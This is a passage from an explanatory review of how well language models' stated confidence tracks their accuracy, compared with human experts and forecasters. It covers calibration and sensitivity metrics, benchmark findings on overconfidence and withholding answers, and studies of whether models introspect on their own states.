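To measure monitoring, researchers usually collect a confidence rating for each answer and compare the ratings with the results. Let fᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let oᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For N answers, the simplest measure is

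overconfidence = (1/N) · Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)

which is the average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. It can hide large errors, because too much confidence on some questions cancels out too little on others.

Expected calibration error avoids most of this cancelling. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each one:

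ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is their accuracy, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". For every possible confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning. If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random,

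AUC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ · P(f_right = f_wrong)

An area of 1 means every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ratings distinguish them no better than chance.

The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity in a single number, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 70% every time. Model B gives 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one.

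| Measure | Model A | Model B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.22 | 0 |

Model B's calibration error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.29. With bins twice as wide, both its ratings would fall in the same bin and the error would drop to 0.22, so studies that use different bins are hard to compare.

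Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence rating, so its ratings can't be used to tell which three answers are wrong. Model B is overconfident, but it rates its three wrong answers lower than the rest. Model B's fault is also easier to correct. A developer who had marked enough of its answers could adjust its 95% ratings to something close to 100% and its 85% ratings to something close to 0%. No such adjustment could separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones.

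The Brier scores are almost equal for quite different reasons, which become clear if we split the score into parts. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the formula

Brier score = O + C − R

where O depends only on accuracy, C is a penalty for poor calibration, and R is a reward for giving right and wrong answers different ratings. For Model A this is 0.21 + 0 − 0. For Model B it is 0.21 + 0.22 − 0.21, so its good sensitivity almost exactly makes up for its poor calibration.

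People's sensitivity can also improve without their calibration improving. In Koriat's experiments, practice made people underconfident about how much they would remember overall, but better at telling which items they would remember.

### Why raw accuracy gets in the way

The two models are easy to compare because they are equally accurate. When accuracy differs, most of these measures change even if monitoring does not. A model that always gives a confidence of 90% is overconfident by 20 points on a test where it gets 70% right. On an easier test where it gets 90% right, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. Its ratings are useless for finding errors on both tests because they are the same for every answer.

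The area under the curve does not have this fault, but it too depends on accuracy. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, however good she is at monitoring. As she learns more, her right answers tend to have stronger evidence behind them than her wrong ones, so her confidence separates them better. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, which models how people make decisions from noisy evidence, someone who monitors perfectly has an area of about 0.66 if she gets 69% of two-choice questions right, and about 0.80 if she gets 84% right. Experts should therefore have larger areas than novices even if the two groups monitor equally well.

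Signal detection theory also offers a correction. Imagine a radiologist who sorts scans into those with a tumour and those without. If H is the share of tumours she detects and F is the share of healthy scans she wrongly calls tumours, her ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If she detects 84% of tumours and wrongly flags 16% of healthy scans, d′ is about 2. Researchers then look at how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, and work out what d′ a person with perfect monitoring would need to produce the same pattern. This value is called meta-d′, and dividing it by her actual d′ gives

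M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the radiologist's confidence reflects all the evidence behind her answers. If her meta-d′ were 1.4, the ratio would be 0.7, and Fleming and Lau would say that 30% of the evidence was lost when she judged her confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs* that the ratio can also exceed 1, which happens when confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer, for example because she noticed something after she had decided.

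*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people doing simple two-choice tasks. The area under the curve and meta-d′ both rose strongly when the task was easier, while the M-ratio changed only a little. But even with 400 answers per person, the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person for studies that compare individuals, so we could learn little about a real model from ten answers like those in the example.

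The M-ratio also requires a choice between two options, and people mostly ask language models open questions. Some researchers get around this by calculating d′ from how confidence relates to right and wrong answers. Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same data, so their ratio is close to 1 however good or bad the monitoring is. An earlier version of Cacioli's own paper had this problem. The current version uses a measure from information theory,

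I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

where H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the model's confidence. It is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

No formula can correct for badly marked answers. Cacioli found that the automatic marking in the earlier versions had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it didn't recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, the model that had ranked first of four for the information in its confidence fell to third.

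### Matching the measure to the requirement

Detecting one's own errors requires sensitivity, so the area under the curve is the natural measure. Telling others how likely an error is, which Cash and Oppenheimer also expect of experts, requires calibration as well. A client who asks Model B one question and gets a wrong answer with 85% confidence will probably trust it, because she has nothing to compare the number with. A daily user could learn to treat 85% as a warning. Model A's confidence ratings would give the one-time client a fair idea of her risk but would never help the regular user find a mistake.

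The M-ratio measures how good monitoring is relative to what someone knows, so it is useful for testing whether people and models differ in monitoring itself. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that one study found similar sensitivity in people and models but did not control for differences in accuracy, so it could not answer that question. For a client, however, it makes no difference whether an expert spots her errors because she monitors well or because she knows a lot, and a novice with a perfect M-ratio may still miss most of her own mistakes. The uncorrected area is therefore the better measure for judging whether a model can do what experts do for their clients, as long as the model and the experts answer the same questions.

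None of these measures covers control. In Koriat and Goldsmith's test, Model B could withhold its three wrong answers and volunteer the other seven, but only if it set its threshold between 85% and 95%. With a threshold of 80%, it would volunteer all ten despite its perfect sensitivity. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) adopts Nelson and Narens's principle that monitoring is useful only when coupled to control. For example, an expert's private doubts don't help the person she is advising if she gives her answer without a warning.

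### How the question about confidence is put

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. They can read the probability it assigns to its answer, or repeat the question and measure how strongly the answers concentrate on one option (output consistency). They can also ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it gives to the word "true". Steyvers and Peters compare such methods to studies of rats, in which researchers infer an animal's confidence from how long it waits for a reward. They think the real test of a model's metacognition is the confidence it states in words or numbers. Stated confidence is the right thing to measure when testing whether a model tells others about its doubts, as experts must, since users normally see nothing else.

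But stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers, usually round ones, made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, which leaves most of the bins for expected calibration error nearly empty. Every model had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20; GPT-5.2's, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings too, so Cacioli's objection applies and it is hard to say what these small gains mean. The number of points on a scale also affects people's ratings.

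The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares seven ways of asking for confidence, including requests for a "probability", a "certainty" and a phrase such as "almost certain". Rewording this request changed the models' stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did.

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it seems to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models questions with possible answers, presenting each answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 18 percentage points on a percentage scale and 27 points on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The question and answer were the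 same in both cases, so the model had no better reason to believe the answer when it seemed to be its own. A test that puts the answers in the user's message therefore tends to make these models look better calibrated than they are in ordinary conversation, where they judge answers they have just given.

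## How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Experts in different fields vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so the standard for judging a model's confidence depends on the field. Weather forecasters do very well. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period just ahead, the stated chance of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of 3 percentage points.

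Forecasters had not always been this good. In 1951, eight of them in Salt Lake City mostly gave chances of rain that were too high, perhaps because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they don't need. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later results partly to forecasters' years of experience with probabilities. Forecasters also find out the next day whether it rained, so they get the rapid and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

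Most people are much worse at judging how likely they are to be right. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who are 90% sure of their answers are typically right about 75% of the time. When people said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, though they were willing to bet money on those answers.

Knowing a subject well does not by itself make someone as well calibrated as a forecaster. In experiments published in 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people who knew more were generally better calibrated, but knowing the field did not improve calibration when the questions were equally difficult for them. They asked psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on psychology.

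As questions get harder, people's confidence falls less than their accuracy. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence only from 65% to 86%. People are therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. An expert finds more of the questions in her field easy, so she will usually seem less overconfident than a novice even if she has no special ability to judge what she knows.

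Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested this more directly with experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to the John Templeton Foundation's summary, *The Overconfidence Game*, experts were less overconfident than non-experts on average, but only because they got more answers right and were rightly confident about those. They were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know".

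Experts give fewer wrong answers than novices, but they may give no more warning when they are wrong. An expert has presumably corrected the mistakes she could detect, so those that remain tend to look right to her. Even so, this pattern weakens Cash and Oppenheimer's claim that experts detect errors in their own thinking.

Other results are more favorable to experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that real experts were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have, though people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts rain forecasters with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research subjects, experts whose confidence decision-makers should discount. A client can't tell which kind of expert she has hired without a record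 of the expert's confidence ratings and the outcomes.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested the pair's earlier predictions about models. Between late 2023 and March 2025, they gave people and chatbots the same five tasks, using the best chatbot versions free to the public. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right in total.

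The first two tasks were about future events. Over ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, 502 people, about 50 each week, predicted the winners of that week's games. They expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5 expected 67.1% and got 66.4%. Google's Bard, now called Gemini, expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. Each chatbot predicted only once a week, so its results come from about 140 games.

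For the 2024 Oscars, 106 people predicted the winners in nine categories, each with five nominees. On average, they got 3.7 right and expected to get 4.3. ChatGPT, run 15 times, averaged 5.2 right, with an average estimate of 5.8. Gemini averaged 6.1 on both measures, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its estimate was off by 0.8 categories in a typical run, compared with 1.7 for people.

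The other tasks were about things somebody already knew. In a version of Pictionary, participants had to work out what 20 quick sketches showed. The trivia questions were hard to look up. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last task used unpublished facts about an unnamed American university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades. In these three tasks, Cash and colleagues asked for an estimate after a short practice round as well as at the end:

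| Task | Participant | Answers right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictionary (20 sketches) | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22 questions) | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
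| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University life (30 questions) | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Cash and colleagues compared the average size of the errors in these estimates. Across the five tasks, a model's estimates were more accurate than people's in 13 comparisons, about as accurate in four and less accurate in seven. The two Claude models did better than people each time, though not always by a clear margin.

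Except in Pictionary, neither people's nor models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones well. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.74 and 0.79 for Pictionary. On trivia, it was 0.50 for people, which is chance, and only 0.65 for the best model, Claude Sonnet. On the university questions, it was between 0.52 and 0.58 for both people and models, so confidence was almost no help in finding mistakes.

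These figures pool everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. When Cash and colleagues calculated the area for each participant separately, people did slightly better than ChatGPT in Pictionary (0.83 compared with 0.77) and slightly better than three of the four models on the university questions. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do, so a hundred runs provide less information than a hundred participants would.

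The participants were Americans recruited online, not experts in football, film or any other subject. The study shows that some models' confidence was about as accurate as an ordinary person's, but this neither supports nor refutes a claim about expertise. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they compared average people with the best models available, and they suggest testing domain experts. Han and Dunning's results make it far from certain that experts would do better than the models.

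One small study did use professionals. Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, gave 20 questions modelled on a coaching exam to five language models and to people who had recently passed the real exam. When they had to pick the worst of several responses to a client, the people were right 30% of the time and the models 40%, and the people were much more overconfident. But only two people took the test, so the result is very weak evidence.

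### Looking back on a task

The table also gives evidence on whether models learn from how a task has gone. Nobody told the participants which of their answers were right, so any improvement in their final estimates had to come from the experience of answering. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer explains that people remember which questions felt hard and adjust their estimates. People's typical error fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches in Pictionary and, less clearly, from 4.84 to 4.28 questions about university life. On trivia it did not change significantly.

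Most of the models did not improve in this way. Gemini's estimates got worse in all three tasks. ChatGPT's got much worse in Pictionary, slightly worse on university life, and stayed about the same on trivia. Claude Sonnet's improved on trivia and got worse on university life. Claude Haiku's improved in both tasks it attempted. This counts against the explanation that models cannot adjust because they have no feelings of ease or difficulty, since Haiku presumably has no more of these feelings than Gemini.

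People and Haiku lowered their estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet always raised theirs, and this simpler pattern fits nearly all of these results. Lowering an estimate that was too high, or raising one that was too low, makes it more accurate whether or not anyone has learned anything. People may simply become less sure of themselves after difficult questions. On trivia, they ended up estimating 9.7 right answers out of 22, when guessing alone would give 11. To show real learning, researchers would have to check whether the people who had done worst also lowered their estimates the most.

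In Pictionary, Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. A person who had done that badly would surely have noticed. ChatGPT's confidence ratings separated right guesses from wrong ones nearly as well as people's did, but it overestimated its total by three and a half sketches.

Such overconfidence can mislead people in everyday tasks. In the same interview, Oppenheimer says he once asked ChatGPT which publications had a better than 30% chance of accepting an opinion piece. He followed its advice, and the acceptance rate was closer to 5%.

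### Hard questions and easy ones

A larger study found that models show the hard-easy effect too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on the questions. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging answers they were given, about half of which were false. On science questions and reading passages, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The overall gap of nine points therefore reflects this mix of questions, and the same models could have appeared underconfident on an easier mix.

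To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses the age at which they will die, and gives the chance that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

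P = Σᵢ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. So while the chance of success rose by 82 points, confidence rose by 46. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found the same kind of muted response in people.

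The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and the actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence ratings that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

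The two groups guessed about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration. Some of the difference may come from size and age, because the chat models included several small or older ones. DeepSeek's models allow a fairer comparison because its reasoning model, R1, and its chat model, V3, share a base model. R1's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3.

It is less clear that reasoning made the models better at judging themselves. In LifeEval, the uncertainty is about when someone will die, so a model can estimate the probabilities if it has learned roughly how deaths are distributed by age. This skill is useful, and part of what clients want from an actuary, but it does not require the model to detect anything about its own thinking. Questions about facts the model may recall incorrectly would better test whether it can do that.

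Michael and colleagues also excluded 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. There were too few to change the averages much, but these responses look most like a careful expert's, and omitting them shows how a calibration test can exclude the behaviour it is meant to measure.

The hard-easy effect can appear in both people and models without a shared psychological bias. Any confidence rating that reflects accuracy imperfectly will tend to stay too close to the average, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for the effect in people and think it applies to models as well.

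### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A client is often better served by an adviser who withdraws a doubtful answer than by one who attaches a number to it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, published in April 2026, tested this in 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 524 questions cover six areas, among them learning made-up words, reading other people's intentions and comparing numbers. In five of the areas, the model answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is

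withdrawal gap = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that withdraws all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and zero for a model that withdraws both at the same rate.

Eight models had an average gap of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39.4 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6 and GPT-5.4 at 27.9. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the areas.

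Accuracy was a poor guide to which models would withdraw their mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal gap was 0.16, so the two were nearly unrelated in this sample. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first for accuracy but ninth for the gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for the gap. The paper overstates the result when it calls the two rankings "largely inverted".

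The individual scores are fragile, partly because each model answered each question only once. Claude Sonnet's gap was 8 points for learning made-up words and 93 points for comparing numbers and similar tasks. The 93-point gap depends on only two wrong answers, because the model got 97.7% of those 88 tasks right. It evidently withdrew both wrong answers, along with about 7% of its right ones. Without those tasks, its average gap would fall from 39 points to about 26. The boundaries between the types of model are also arbitrary, and moving them by five percentage points would put nine or ten of the 20 models in a different group.

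Gemini 3 Flash also had few errors to withdraw, making only about 14 mistakes in the four areas scored as right or wrong. A system that is right about 96% of the time can reasonably keep every answer, unless it can identify which ones are wrong.

The sixth area tested whether models seek help before answering. A correct answer earned full credit without help and half credit after a hint, while declining the question earned a quarter. Under these rules, a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which the paper interprets as a failure to regulate their behaviour. Sonnet's policy looks sensible, however, since it scored 0.91, compared with 0.80 for Claude Haiku, which asked for hints more often. Testing whether Sonnet can change its policy would require harsher penalties for wrong answers.

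Seventeen of the 20 models got all six trick questions about made-up words wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was correct. Experts in Han and Dunning's study were also confident in their mistakes. Lichtenstein and colleagues, however, had warned that nobody can look well calibrated on questions that mislead almost everyone, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia. The six questions show that many models can be confidently wrong on the same questions, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

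The battery did not test people, so it cannot show whether a gap of 30 or 40 points is good by human standards.

### Questions that should go unanswered

Professionals sometimes have to recognise that a question has no good answer, at least on the information they have. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) built a medical exam called MetaMedQA to test whether language models can do this. They added options for "none of the above" and for not knowing to ordinary licensing questions. They also included questions with missing information and questions about an invented organ.

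All twelve models tested had serious trouble telling when they couldn't answer a question correctly. They often gave confident answers when the correct option was missing, and they rarely recognised when a question was one nobody could answer.

However, exams may make this behaviour more likely. Students learn that every question has an answer and that guessing carries no penalty, and a model trained on exam questions could pick up the same habit. GPT-4o did better when the prompt warned it about the unusual questions, so it had some ability to recognise them that it didn't use by default. Griot and colleagues did not give the exam to doctors, who might also have picked an answer out of habit. But doctors in a consultation get no warning that a patient's question may be unanswerable, so a fair test of expertise should not depend on one.

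Developers can change how often a model declines to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini is slightly ahead. But only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with almost half of the newer model's. The newer model also chose fairly well which questions to decline. If the two models knew about the same amount and the newer one had declined half the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% of all the questions correctly.

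Other companies' models still answered nearly everything. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that penalised wrong answers but not refusals. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at just over half. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time rather than declining. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only about a quarter of the time. In the battery, too, Gemini models kept almost every answer, while Haiku withdrew many of its mistakes. Because the two tests agree despite using different questions and methods, the difference between these families of models is probably real.

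### Predicting success at longer tasks

People increasingly give models whole jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large program. An experienced contractor can usually tell before starting whether she can do a job, and she revises that judgment as she works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests whether models can do the same with programming tasks.

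Every model overestimated its chance of success, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at these predictions, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

Barkan and colleagues asked models for new estimates as they worked through tasks with many steps. Several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, similar to what happened to ChatGPT and Gemini in Pictionary, even though the models here had much more information, including error messages and the results of their own commands. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, so the advantage that Michael and colleagues found for them on LifeEval may not extend to judging their own work. Noticing that a repair is failing seems to be a separate skill from working out the odds of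 an event.

In another experiment, models could accept or refuse a series of paid tasks, and failure cost them money. Their choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they lost money because they had overestimated those chances. After seeing that they had failed earlier tasks, some models became more cautious and did considerably better, while others hardly changed. This suggests that at least some models can correct their confidence during a conversation when they are told their results, whereas Cash and colleagues' participants had to do so without being told theirs.

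In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models' monitoring was poor in this experiment, but their control was adequate because they acted sensibly on their estimates. This is a narrower fault than a general lack of metacognition. A company that uses such a model could improve its decisions by lowering the estimates to match the model's past record.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Cash and colleagues tested several generations of chatbots over about a year and a half and saw no clear improvement in how well the chatbots' confidence matched their accuracy. The battery showed no single trend with model size either. On its calibration questions, the withdrawal gap rose with size among GPT-5.4 models, fell among Alibaba's Qwen models and stayed flat among Google's Gemma models. These differences between companies suggest that how a model is trained affects its calibration more than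 its size does.

The most recent models in these comparisons came out in early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Many of the figures for overconfidence will have fallen simply because newer models get more questions right. A fair comparison between generations needs questions that are equally hard for each model, just as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's psychology and general knowledge questions were equally hard for their students.

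Questions that models get wrong are becoming harder to find. At the error rates of the best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam, a model would get only two to four of a hundred simple questions wrong, too few to show reliably whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

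## Whether models' confidence comes from access to their own states

A model whose confidence drops when it is about to make a mistake may be monitoring its own thinking, or it may be good at judging how hard questions are. A teacher can predict that her pupils will do worse on the date of an obscure treaty than on the capital of France, without knowing what any particular pupil remembers. A model could estimate its chances in the same way. Calibration and sensitivity scores cannot distinguish these explanations because they only measure how confidence relates to accuracy.

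The difference matters to Cash and Oppenheimer's argument because they doubted that a model could learn anything from how its own attempt went. If they are right, even a model with accurate confidence is not detecting errors in its own thinking.

The ability they doubt is a form of introspection. An introspective report draws on the states it describes and not only on what an outside observer could infer. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to go by what you say and do.

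### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model given the same outside evidence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a 2024 test of this by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. They trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it, and Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access.

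Song and colleagues object that the models also differed in their training data and design. A model might predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A fairer comparison would be between nearly identical models, so they tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

In their grammar experiment, they used pairs of sentences that were nearly the same, except that one was grammatical and the other was not. They worked out each model's direct preference from the probabilities it gave to the sentences:

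direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model about the sentences in words, for instance which was better English, and measured how strongly its answer favoured one sentence. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. After accounting for how similar the models were, Song and colleagues found no such advantage in this experiment or in a second one on predicting the next word. The correlation between a model's answers about grammar and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

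This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar does not reveal the probabilities it uses to write. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because a model can answer "Which is the better English sentence?" from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The larger models' answers were also more accurate than grammar judgments based on their probabilities.

Other tests have also produced evidence against privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could sometimes work out its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is, from a sentence it had just written. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters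 for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than another model did. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, as any reader of the sentence might have done.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that training a model to explain another model's activations usually works better when it starts as a copy of that other model. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position in the dispute between Binder and Song. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. But it denies that such results show any explicit awareness of how the model is processing something.

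None of these tests asked models to predict their own mistakes, which is what experts need to do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models with 7 to 9 billion weights had privileged information about their own mistakes. They recorded a model's activations as it read a question and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to make the same prediction from another model's activations.

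On the full sets of questions, another model's activations usually predicted a model's errors about as well as its own did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly three-quarters or more of the questions, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations were more informative for factual questions but not for mathematics. The advantage was small. After the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in area under the ROC curve on the two factual sets with the clearest results.

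The contrast between subjects makes sense. Whether a model remembers a fact depends partly on what its training text included, which an outsider cannot see. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself, so anyone who understands the problem can judge it. The study shows only that the activations contain the information, and a model might not use it when stating its confidence.

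### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can try to teach models to use information about their own states. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question before answering it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the models' estimates were less well calibrated on them.

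Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns from this kind of training. In September 2026 they reported on ten small open models that answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. They took a model's accuracy on a question to be the probability it gave to the correct option. They also calculated its output consistency, which ignores whether the favoured option is correct. For a question with M options, to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

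output consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Three imaginary answers to a question with four options show how consistency and accuracy can come apart:

| Probabilities the model gives | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% to the right option, 1% to each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
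| 25% to every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% to one wrong option, 1% to each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Yax and colleagues then added a small number of trainable weights to each model, along with a probe that turns its final activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. They kept some topics out of training, so a model might be trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, and tested on ophthalmology.

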